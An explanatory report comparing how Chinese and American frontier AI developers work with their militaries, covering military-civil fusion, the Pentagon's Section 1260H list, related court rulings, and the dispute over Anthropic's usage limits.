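# How Chinese and American frontier AI developers work with their militaries: a comparison

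## What is being compared, and how military-civil fusion began

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models near the leading edge of the field. American developers include Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and xAI (now part of the rocket company SpaceX). Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba (an e-commerce and cloud computing group).

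The armed forces of both countries want frontier AI. American developers and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) announce many of their deals in press releases. Claims about Chinese developers' military ties come more often from those accusing them. For example, the Pentagon has put Alibaba on its Section 1260H list of firms it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Asia Times reported that Alibaba says it operates independently of China's military.

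Observers disagree about whether Chinese and American AI developers' military ties differ in kind, or only in degree and in how visible they are to the public. Those who see a difference in kind point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defense sectors so that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can draw on civilian technology. They think the policy leaves Chinese companies unable to refuse the state. Others think both governments are securing access to frontier AI by different means.

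### Forms of defense engagement

Defense engagement is anything a developer itself does for a military, and the level of involvement varies widely. In the lightest form, general commercial access, the military buys much the same product as any other large customer. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025, comes close to this. Service members and civilian staff use its AI tools for unclassified work, and the War Department counted more than 1.3 million users after five months.

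A government model variant takes more effort, because the developer builds or adjusts a model for government users. Anthropic calls its line of such models Claude Gov. OpenAI promised custom models for national security when it started its "OpenAI for Government" programme, according to The Washington Times. In classified deployment, a model runs on networks that carry secret information. Among the Pentagon's first GenAI.mil partners, only Anthropic had models on such networks at the time, through a partnership with the data analysis company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

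Some developers also work jointly with weapons makers. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* noted that OpenAI's defense partner is Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems. Finally, a developer can do research for the military. OpenAI's 2025 contract is an example. Breaking Defense (2025) described it as an order for prototypes for both office functions and frontline operations.

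One agreement can include several of these forms. Anthropic's 2025 award from the Pentagon, for example, is a prototyping agreement, but the company named Claude Gov among the products it would bring to the work. The distinctions still matter because "works with the military" can describe a company whose assistant drafts memos or one whose model is inside a weapon system.

The Pentagon's procurement language can make a deal look larger or more settled than it is. Anthropic's award is a "prototype other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explained as a binding deal for research and prototypes that is exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the Pentagon had legally committed just under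 $2 million to OpenAI at the time of its award.

A cloud service also needs a security authorisation, graded by Impact Level, before it can handle Pentagon data. Level 5, where GenAI.mil operates, covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, the middle of the three American classification grades. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarises the rules for Level 6, which require the provider to keep data on dedicated infrastructure that is physically separate from customers outside the federal government and connected only to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information.

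Sources disagree about what Level 7 covers. DefenseScoop describes it as the most stringent level, for top secret and other highly sensitive material, while DW reported that Levels 6 and 7 both stop at Secret. The Pentagon's public cloud guide does not resolve the disagreement because it ends at Level 6, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*. DefenseScoop's description better explains why a separate Level 7 would exist, but the question remains unsettled. A signed agreement also does not amount to an authorisation. When the Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies would deploy AI at both levels, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them already had clearance to do so.

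Open-weight models need separate treatment because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines. If a PLA laboratory did this with a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek would receive no order or payment and might never learn of it. A Chinese military paper or tender that mentions the model would therefore be evidence about the PLA's choices. Evidence of engagement by DeepSeek would have to show something the company did for the military, such as signing a contract, sending engineers or adapting the model to a military task.

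The same rule applies to American companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that the department had sought out open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones and signed them up for work on classified networks. Only signing up counts as engagement. But a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withhold that model from a particular army, whatever its licence forbids.

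### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a difference in kind from one of degree:

1. Did the firm consent to the military's use of its technology?
2. Could it set terms, for example through a usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with a model?
3. What happens to it if it refuses?
4. Can outsiders check the answers?

For the ties to differ in kind, firms in one country must have something that firms in the other lack. The obvious candidate is a real option to refuse military work. If an American developer can refuse and stay in business while a Chinese developer has no way to refuse, the difference is one of kind. If both can refuse but one faces worse consequences for doing so, the difference is one of degree. If firms in both countries supply their militaries on similar terms but only the American firms publicise it, the difference is one of visibility.

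A company's consent means little if refusing would ruin it, so a signed contract does not settle the first question until the third is answered. A legal right to refuse is not enough either, because a government can punish a company for refusing without formally removing that right.

The answer to the fourth question limits how much confidence the other three answers deserve, and neither country does well on it. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter complaining that the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI while releasing "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails against misuse. Warren is a Democratic critic of the administration, but her complaint concerns documents that the Pentagon could publish if it wished. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) built the largest public dataset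 of its kind from AI purchase notices that the PLA had published. They warn that it excludes classified purchases and almost certainly understates what the Chinese defense sector buys, so failing to find a Chinese contract is weak evidence that none exists.

### From Deng's reforms to Xi's national strategy

Chinese leaders have tried to bring military and civilian industry closer together since the end of the Mao era. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a strategy called civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*). It encouraged state-owned companies with military ties to make civilian and dual-use goods, in order to help the economy and make the defense sector more efficient. The arms industry was meant to benefit the rest of the economy more than the other way around. McFaul and colleagues date the newer term, military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), to 2007, when Hu Jintao was president.

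The policy became a national strategy under Xi Jinping. In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (The Diplomat, 2026), Ryan Martinson dates the change to 2015, when Xi called in March for China to "deeply implement" the strategy and a defense white paper gave it its own subsection. The 13th Five-Year Plan, issued in 2016, also had a subsection on it, with sea, space and cyberspace as priority fields. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and commissions in all the provinces followed. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, considers fusion perhaps the most significant of China's seven national development strategies.

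McFaul and colleagues identify two ways in which the policy is supposed to modernise the military. One is technology transfer, in which closer ties between the sectors should let the PLA draw on the wider economy's technology and resources. Chinese policy calls transfer in this direction *min can jun*, which analysts translate as "spin-on", and it is the part of the policy that matters for an AI company. "Spin-off" is the reverse, the transfer of military technology into civilian products.

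The other aim is to increase competition for military orders, which state-owned conglomerates had dominated for decades. Beijing wanted to lower the barriers for civilian bidders. In mid-2016, it published a list of sectors in which it encouraged private firms to contribute, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*. McFaul and colleagues judge that the procurement reforms have had mixed results. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* argued in 2019 that China drew part of its inspiration from the United States, and urged readers to note both the parallels and the distinctions between the two countries' concepts.

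Neither aim, as stated, obliges a company to do anything. American officials nonetheless presented fusion as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China, whether private, state-owned or foreign, must share their technologies with the military, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that they must do so "under penalty of law". These claims can be confirmed only by China's statutes on duties to the state, because the history of the policy shows what the leadership wanted from civilian firms but not what it could do to one that declined.

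### The missing phrase in the 15th Five-Year Plan

By the time Pompeo spoke, the phrase "military-civil fusion" was already disappearing from official language. Martinson finds that Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, the last year it appeared in the government's annual work report. It is absent from the outlines of the 14th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2021, and the 15th, which was issued on March 13, 2026 and runs to 2030. Companies also began to avoid it. *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) found that listed firms were obscuring the name of a state-run fund for dual-use technology.

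The new plan keeps the substance of military-civil fusion. In EUCLERA's English translation, Chapter 56 promises to align military and civilian planning, share resources between the two sides, make their standards interoperable and improve the channel for "military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from civilians. The Chinese text calls this a "green channel", meaning a fast track, a detail lost in the translation. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026), Tang identifies the green channel as a new element in the five-year plans of the Xi era and treats the whole chapter as military-civil fusion under another heading. The chapter does not mention AI developers or require private companies to hand over their technology.

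The goal in the heading, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", goes back to the 2015 fusion strategy, which Jamestown describes as aiming for a single national strategic system. Janes, the defense publisher, found similar wording in a party communiqué on the 14th plan and linked it to fusion at the time. The drafters therefore kept the policy's goal when they dropped the name "military-civil fusion".

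Analysts explain the change in different ways. Martinson calls it concealment, arguing that fusion had become a major source of friction with Washington and a ground for American visa and investment restrictions, so Beijing stopped talking about it but continued the policy. Asia Times suggests that Beijing may want to reduce that friction, but also that the policy may be evolving into a more indirect and integrated form. The Indian defense institute MP-IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* presents "National Strategic Integration" as the successor to fusion, which would mean the new term reflects a development of the policy rather than an attempt to hide it. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and the goals for reforming the defense sector have not changed.

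Martinson has the best evidence that the policy survived. The 2022 revision of the party charter kept the strategy, and several provincial commissions still existed years after the term had gone out of use. An appendix to Guangdong province's five-year plan lists a separate plan for the "deep development" of fusion, which the province never released. In Qingdao, a laboratory that works with the PLA Navy's submarine academy simply took the word out of its name. This evidence shows continuity better than it shows motive, since officials who had moved on to a broader concept might also have kept the old offices open. It also comes from provincial bureaucracies and marine research institutes, and none of it concerns a company that trains AI models.

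Tang writes that civilian firms remain excluded from the defense supply chain. The military's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still adjusting the procedures by which firms qualify to take part. The green channel is meant to remedy this problem, which suggests that for much of the past decade the usual difficulty for a Chinese company was getting into military work. The plan does not address what happens to a company that the PLA wants but that would rather stay out.

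## The case that Chinese developers' military ties differ in kind

People who see a difference in kind believe that a Chinese company cannot refuse to work with the military. They argue first that the Communist Party commands the army, runs the government and can direct any company in the country, whoever owns the shares. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Ford’s Partner in Billion-Dollar Michigan EV Factory Is a Chinese Military Company*, "There is no such thing as a private company in China."

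Proponents also argue that Chinese companies have legal duties to help the state and no right to decline, which is the claim behind Pompeo's phrase "under penalty of law". A company without a clear legal right to decline might still hold out if it could sue the government, or if newspapers would report how officials treated it. Proponents think China has no court that would rule against the army and no press free to take the company's side.

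If all this is right, a Chinese developer's commercial status is weak evidence of whether the PLA can use its technology. A company might sell only chatbots and cloud services today because the PLA has not yet asked for anything else. In a June 2026 press release, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, the Pentagon said fusion lets the PLA acquire technology from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities". *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, takes a similar view and argues that Beijing's commitment to fusion is growing, citing the new five-year plan and the autonomous weapons the PLA has recently displayed.

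The argument depends on the claims that nothing in China protects a company that refuses to comply and that something in the United States does. State power over companies is not enough to distinguish the two countries, because the US government can also direct companies in some circumstances. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets it require them to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defense. The lack of a statutory right to refuse is not enough either, since such a right would offer little protection without a judge to enforce it. The argument does not need military-civil fusion, because a party able to direct any company would not need a special policy to do so.

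### How the concern became a list

Congress acted on this concern in Section 1260H of the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the Pentagon to publish its list every year. An older law, Section 1237 of the 1999 act, originally covered only companies that the PLA owned or controlled, as Lawfare's *Communist Chinese Military Companies and Section 1237* explains. Section 1260H also covers companies in which the PLA has no stake.

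To qualify, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and be engaged in "providing commercial services, manufacturing, producing, or exporting". It must also have a military connection, which the original law allowed the Pentagon to establish in either of two ways. It could find that the PLA, or another body under the party's Central Military Commission, owned or controlled the company or used it as an agent, officially or unofficially. Or it could identify the company as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The original text, reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), counted a company as a contributor if it met any one of these descriptions:

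- It knowingly received state assistance through science and technology efforts begun under China's military-industrial planning apparatus.
- It had an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), including research partnerships and projects.
- It received assistance, direction or policy guidance from the state agency for defense science and industry.
- China's cabinet defined it as a "defense enterprise".
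- It had premises in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, an affiliation with one, or state assistance through one.
- It held a military production licence.
- It advertised on a military procurement platform.
- The Secretary of Defense considered it appropriate to include.

Some of these are signs of military business, such as obtaining a weapons production licence, which a company presumably does because it wants military work. Others, such as having a factory in a particular industrial park, are common in a state-led economy and may not mean that the company wants such work. The argument for a difference in kind depends on whether a company could refuse the PLA, and none of the descriptions covers that.

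Congress widened the definition in December 2024. Judge Garcia (2026) summarised the changes for the federal appeals court in Washington in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. Contributors now include affiliates of the PLA and of the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages China's state-owned companies, as well as any company the Chinese government has selected as a "Single Champion", an industrial policy award. The Pentagon must now publish its reason for listing each company.

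### The grounds for Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu

The Pentagon added Tencent, a messaging and gaming company that also develops AI, to its list in January 2025. It took longer to add Alibaba and the search company Baidu. Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg reportedly told congressional committees on October 7, 2025 that both belonged on the list, according to a letter that Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025) sent to the Pentagon that December.

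The Pentagon posted a version naming the two companies on February 13, 2026, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation (Fortune, 2026). FDD connects the withdrawal to President Trump's trip to Beijing in May. The Pentagon published the list again on June 8, after the trip. It was almost identical to the February version, except that it kept two memory chip makers which that version had dropped, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). The total rose from 134 entities to 188, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026).

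This sequence suggests that diplomacy affected when the Pentagon published its findings. The findings could still be right, but a company's presence on the list at a given moment is only a rough guide to its military ties. American agencies have also disagreed about which companies have such ties. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* compared earlier US lists aimed at China's military and found that only 20 of 86 entities appeared on all of them.

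The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Pentagon's reasons very briefly. In the same two sentences for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, an AI company known for image recognition, the Pentagon says that each is indirectly affiliated with SASAC and that each is a military-civil fusion contributor because of an affiliation with MIIT. Tencent's entry has one sentence, which cites an indirect affiliation with the PLA.

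The Pentagon does not explain what any of these affiliations involves, and it names no product or service that the four companies supplied to the military. Alibaba's entry also omits a White House accusation from November 2025, which FDD mentions, that the company had helped the Chinese military find weaknesses in American networks. The Pentagon may hold classified evidence, but its public case is based on the companies' connections to the state.

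The significance of an affiliation with MIIT depends on what it involves. The ministry oversees universities with deep ties to the defense industry, as Moolenaar and colleagues point out, and a joint weapons project with one of them would be a serious military tie. But MIIT also regulates much of China's civilian technology sector, so any large internet company has to deal with it.

The Pentagon has relied on this ground before, when it first listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, in January 2024 solely because of an affiliation with MIIT. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon said it had new information, and in October 2024 it replaced the decision with one that added three grounds. The judge upheld the listing on one of the new grounds without deciding whether the MIIT affiliation would have been enough.

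Moolenaar and colleagues had also asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek. The June notice does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. This might be because a listed company must operate in the United States, though the Pentagon has not said so. If the party-state can direct any firm, their absence from the list is no reassurance, because all three are just as available to the PLA as Alibaba is.

### What listing does in law

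Americans can still buy a listed company's products and trade its shares, because a listing is not a sanction. The market reaction in June was mild, with Alibaba's American shares falling 1% on the day of the announcement and Baidu's falling 2.1%, according to Fortune.

The main legal effect of being listed is to cut a company off from federal money. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with listed companies. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expected little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies involved. From 2027, the Pentagon also cannot buy listed companies' products through third parties. Similar limits apply to contracts and grants from the Department of Homeland Security and to support from the Department of Energy.

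In November 2025, Alibaba said a listing would not affect its business because it did no work related to US military procurement (Global Times, *Chinese firms reject claims as having ‘no basis’*). By June 2026, it was suing the Pentagon and claiming irreparable harm, including from the label itself, which it said branded it an instrument of the Chinese military (NDTV, *Alibaba Sues US For Being Linked To Chinese Military*).

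Another part came from the law's lobbying rule, which barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed firm. Washington's lobbying firms had to choose between Chinese clients and American defense contractors, and they dropped the Chinese clients, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. On October 26, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee in California ordered the government to stop enforcing the rule against Alibaba. She found that the company was likely to succeed in arguing that the rule violated its free speech rights, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*. She left Alibaba on the list because she wanted to see the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the designation.

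### What judges have accepted as proof

Courts have already ruled on other Chinese companies' designations. In March 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi won a preliminary injunction against its designation under the older Section 1237. The court found that the Pentagon's record did not adequately show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with Xiaomi. It also rejected the argument that a company qualifies for designation simply because its product has both civilian and military uses.

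Hesai's case tested the newer law. Its lawyers argued that only companies that supply the Chinese government or military for defense purposes contribute to the "defense industrial base". The Pentagon argued that making any dual-use product was enough. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman rejected both readings. He reasoned that almost every product has some possible military use, so the Pentagon's reading would make the phrase meaningless. But he thought Hesai's reading ignored China's use of civilian innovation for military purposes, the problem Congress was trying to address. Under the middle standard he adopted, a company contributes if its technology has "substantial military application", even if the Chinese military neither buys nor uses the company's own product.

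Friedman then upheld the listing. He held that Hesai was a military-civil fusion contributor because it had built or planned facilities in two zones that Chinese authorities used partly to promote fusion. The Pentagon relied mainly on one article from the website Defense One, which it had left out of the original record, to show that Hesai's sensors had substantial military application. Friedman also gave weight to two government-backed research projects and to the Pentagon's expertise in military technology. Frontier AI models, Chinese or American, would probably meet his standard for military application easily, since both countries' armed forces want them.

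The appeals court reversed his decision in August 2026 without ruling on his reading of the statute. Judge Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the designation final. But the court left the designation in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

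Four days earlier, the same court had issued a split ruling on DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones. DJI also complained that it had received no advance notice, but it lost because it argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, and the court noted that it was still the market leader. The judges also accepted the Pentagon's finding that DJI was receiving state assistance. A Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised the company as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. According to a news article, there were 1,636 such centres.

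On appeal, DJI won on the question of whether it contributed to China's defense industry. The Pentagon had blacked out all its reasoning on that point except the heading, and the lower court had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court ruled that judges cannot supply reasons for an agency, and sent the question back so the lower court could examine the classified version.

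In both cases the judges applied a lenient standard, asking only whether a reasonable person could accept the Pentagon's evidence as adequate. A judge who upholds a finding under this standard has not independently determined that the company works with the PLA. Friedman did not require evidence of any supply to the Chinese military, and the evidence the appeals court accepted against DJI concerned subsidies.

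The litigation offers some support for the view that the ties differ in kind. Companies that the Pentagon associates with a rival army sued it in American courts and won on several points. On that view, a Chinese developer that refused the PLA would lack this sort of protection at home, although these lawsuits concern a label rather than a military's demand for technology.

### From status to conduct

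Critics say the Pentagon's tests are too broad. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Hesai argued that the Pentagon's reading would let it label almost any business in China a military company, including hundreds of American and international ones. Hesai said Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm could qualify because they were also present in fusion zones. DJI said Volkswagen and Nissan held the same technology-centre status that the Pentagon had used against it.

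The judges rejected these arguments but did not show that the examples were wrong. Friedman found nothing in the law to stop the Pentagon from listing an American company's subsidiary that met the other conditions. In DJI's case, Garcia wrote that the companies might not be comparable, and that either way the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

Defenders of the list can reply that the risk lies in Beijing's power to compel a company, whatever the company has supplied so far. Some American lawmakers, for example, worry that Beijing could force DJI to put a backdoor in its drones, even though it does not make military ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge rules that drone maker DJI is affiliated with China’s defense industry*. On this reasoning, the comparison with Qualcomm or Volkswagen fails if a company based outside China could refuse such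 an order and survive.

The reply is strong where the purpose is to protect American buyers. A Pentagon lawyer told Friedman that the main concern behind the law was the safety of the government's supply chain, more than China getting ahead militarily. A buyer has good reason to care about what someone could force a supplier to do later, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong yet.

But officials also use the list to make claims about what companies are doing now. After the June update, Moolenaar said in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post that the listed companies "are working with the Chinese military". The Pentagon's published grounds do not establish this for Alibaba or Baidu. Nor do they establish that either company would be unable to refuse such work, because a company affiliated with a ministry could still have some room to refuse.

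The companies' denials, even if accurate, do not show that Alibaba or Baidu could turn down the PLA. According to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, Alibaba says in its lawsuit that it has an independent board with no military affiliations and builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing. Baidu says it designs its products for civilian use.

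Evidence that a Chinese developer had supplied the PLA would not by itself show a difference in kind, because the developer might have done so by choice. A senior State Department official, quoted by Moolenaar and colleagues, alleged that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. If that is true, DeepSeek has a real military tie, but American companies have ties of the same kind. Better evidence for a difference in kind would be a Chinese developer that tried to refuse the PLA and could not.

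## The case that both systems converge on state access

People who think the two systems are converging argue that Washington, like Beijing, intends to have frontier AI for its armed forces and will press a developer that holds back. They can accept that Beijing is able to compel a Chinese company. Much of their writing dates from early 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The label is a legal finding that excludes a supplier from certain defense procurement.

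There are three versions of the argument. The functional version is that any great power now needs private AI companies for its military strength, so both states will secure access to them. The coercive version is the accusation that Washington is adopting Beijing's methods. The approving version is that closer ties between AI developers and the military are good. Many people accept one version and reject another, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

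### Military need

Asia Times makes the functional version of the case most directly, arguing that China and the United States are "converging on a common reality" in which military power depends on mobilising private companies. Its American example is the 2026 war with Iran, where a targeting system that included Claude helped US forces identify and strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Its Chinese example is the White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving the PLA customer data and AI services, which Alibaba denies. The article supports its conclusion better for the United States than for China, because the American example involves a known product used in a known operation, while the Chinese one is a disputed allegation.

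The technology analyst Ben Thompson reaches a similar conclusion in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, where he argues that relations between states depend on their ability to project force and coerce others. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), Thompson imagines a private company that develops nuclear weapons and tries to dictate terms to the US military. He thinks the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a developer that insists on controlling its military uses is building a rival centre of power. Thompson concedes that current models are not nearly that powerful.

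He also points out that Americans elected their government but not Anthropic's management, which Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* repeats with approval. This argument from democracy may justify the Pentagon's position but cannot justify Beijing's, so only the argument from power applies to both countries.

Competition between the two militaries adds to the pressure. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that each side sees the other's new deployments as a reason to devote equal or greater resources to catching up. He thinks neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI.

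The functional version of this argument would be wrong if militaries could get good enough AI without the developers' cooperation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* points out that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, often under licences that allow government use. The PLA can download such models too. If these models were good enough, neither military would need to press a company for access. But an article in War on the Rocks describes the Pentagon's most advanced systems as tied to the frontier models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It adds that access is necessary but not sufficient, because the military still has to integrate, test and deploy the models.

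This version predicts that states will insist on access. If a government wanted a company's model, was refused and left the company alone, that would also be evidence against this version.

### Borrowed methods

The coercive version of the argument is about how a government gets access. Before the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's AI industry, said in Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI’s deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that the threats "copy the worst aspects of China's military-civil fusion strategy".

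Ding's objection is partly practical. He argued that forcing companies into military obligations may gain China some technology in the short term but undermines the trust on which long-term partnerships between the commercial and defense sectors depend. If he is right, Washington would undermine that trust in the United States by using the same methods.

Some on the American right agree. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government may set rules for what it buys but objects to threats meant to change the ethical limits of a company's product. It quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who wrote that the threats resemble "how Beijing is approaching AI". *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concludes more narrowly that Washington will now use tools designed for foreign adversaries against its own companies.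 This conclusion is easier to defend because it does not depend on how China treats Chinese firms.

Washington did not need to borrow such methods if it has long used them. In Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, Andrew Sharp writes that government pressure on private businesses is nothing new in American history. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and the Cato writer had already criticised the Biden administration for threatening to use it on AI companies.

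The comparison also assumes that Beijing usually gets technology by force. Kania told a US congressional commission (*Elsa Kania Testimony*, 2023) that coercing Chinese companies to transfer technology to the PLA is "certainly feasible" but unlikely to work systematically or on a large scale. She found that Chinese policy had relied mainly on incentives and reforms. If so, the threats against Anthropic were closer to what American critics fear about military-civil fusion than to how it usually works. A series of documented cases of Beijing forcing AI developers into military work would strengthen Ding's comparison.

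The early evidence on Ding's prediction about trust is mixed. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Vox. Yet both companies were among the eight that had agreed by May 2026 to deploy AI on classified networks, according to *Drawing the Line* (2026) by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The threats plainly did not make cooperation collapse. But Ding had allowed for short-term gains, and a company may sign because it is afraid. A better test will be whether developers keep offering their newest models and best engineers when they could safely refuse.

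### Closer ties as policy

Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the Pentagon and frontier developers should work more closely together. They wrote the article after examining thousands of the PLA's public procurement requests.

The researchers found that the PLA is experimenting quickly and fairly cheaply with existing AI, often on short deadlines. Beijing also offers subsidies and tax incentives to technology companies that adapt their products for defense. Several Chinese projects resemble American programs, such as the Replicator Initiative for buying thousands of cheap drones. They therefore expect any technological lead to be short-lived, and think the competition will depend on which military can develop and scale new capabilities faster.

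They argue that faster purchasing will not be enough for the United States. Military staff need training on tools that change rapidly, and commanders cannot depend on AI systems until they are more reliable, transparent and secure. Frontier developers know the technology best, so the Pentagon should build closer relationships with them and pay for field engineers and data scientists as well as software licences.

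For the same reason, the authors regret the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and call for partnerships instead of "dramatic public spats". McFaul told Axios that the break would leave the government without some of the best American models (*The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*, 2026). The authors' case for military access is therefore compatible with Ding's case against threats. They also expect one difference between the two militaries to remain. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI systems, while the PLA may be tempted to use AI to make up for its inexperienced officers.

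Developers make a version of this argument themselves. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a discussion hosted by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute with representatives of both companies, one guest spoke of getting the best possible technology to the US government first and then to its closest allies. AI companies, defense contractors and senior officers also meet publicly, as they did at the 2025 AI+ Expo in Washington, which The Wire China called America's "own military-civil fusion fair".

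Pei-Shiue Hsieh of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research worries about what would happen without such ties. In a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, he asks whether the world would be safer if Anthropic's resistance spread through Silicon Valley and held back the US military while China integrated AI without restraint.

The evidence for the approving version has gaps. Procurement requests show what the PLA wants, which may be more than it gets. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul acknowledge that the PLA lacks combat experience and much of the data it needs. If most of the projects failed, or if the PLA's speed came from state-owned suppliers, China's example would give the Pentagon less reason to draw closer to private developers.

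Embedded engineers may also have less influence than the authors hope. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Vox that OpenAI's engineers could at most alert their company to a problem. Without a prohibition in the contract, OpenAI would have no right to make the Pentagon stop. Some advocates of closer ties also have money at stake. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes Silicon Valley companies as having remade defense contracting and gained access to Pentagon money.

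### Chinese views of American ties

Chinese officials were using the functional argument well before the Anthropic dispute. In December 2020, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying said that integrating military and civilian development was common international practice and accused Washington of a "double standard", according to Xinhua's *China slams US remarks against military-civilian integration policy* (2020). She dated American "military-civil fusion" to before the First World War and gave Lockheed Martin as an example. Lockheed shows that an American company can serve both civilian and military customers, but it provides little evidence about whether a company can refuse military work.

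Hua's claim also reflects how Chinese specialists talk. Kania wrote in The Strategy Bridge that Chinese military researchers routinely describe American practices as fusion. They still cite a 1990s report on civil-military integration by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The PLA has set up both a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and an office in Shenzhen that some Chinese reports call "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon unit that works with commercial technology companies.

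In 2026, Chinese officials turned to criticising the US military's use of AI. In March, defense ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' technology. He said that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes ethical restraint and accountability in war, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reported that he also warned of a future like the one in *The Terminator*. Xinhua's report does not mention whether a Chinese company could restrict how the PLA uses the company's models.

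In June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) also announced measures that it presented partly as a response to the Section 1260H listing of Chinese companies. It said it had placed ten American entities under export restrictions and taken action against 46 American companies in government procurement.

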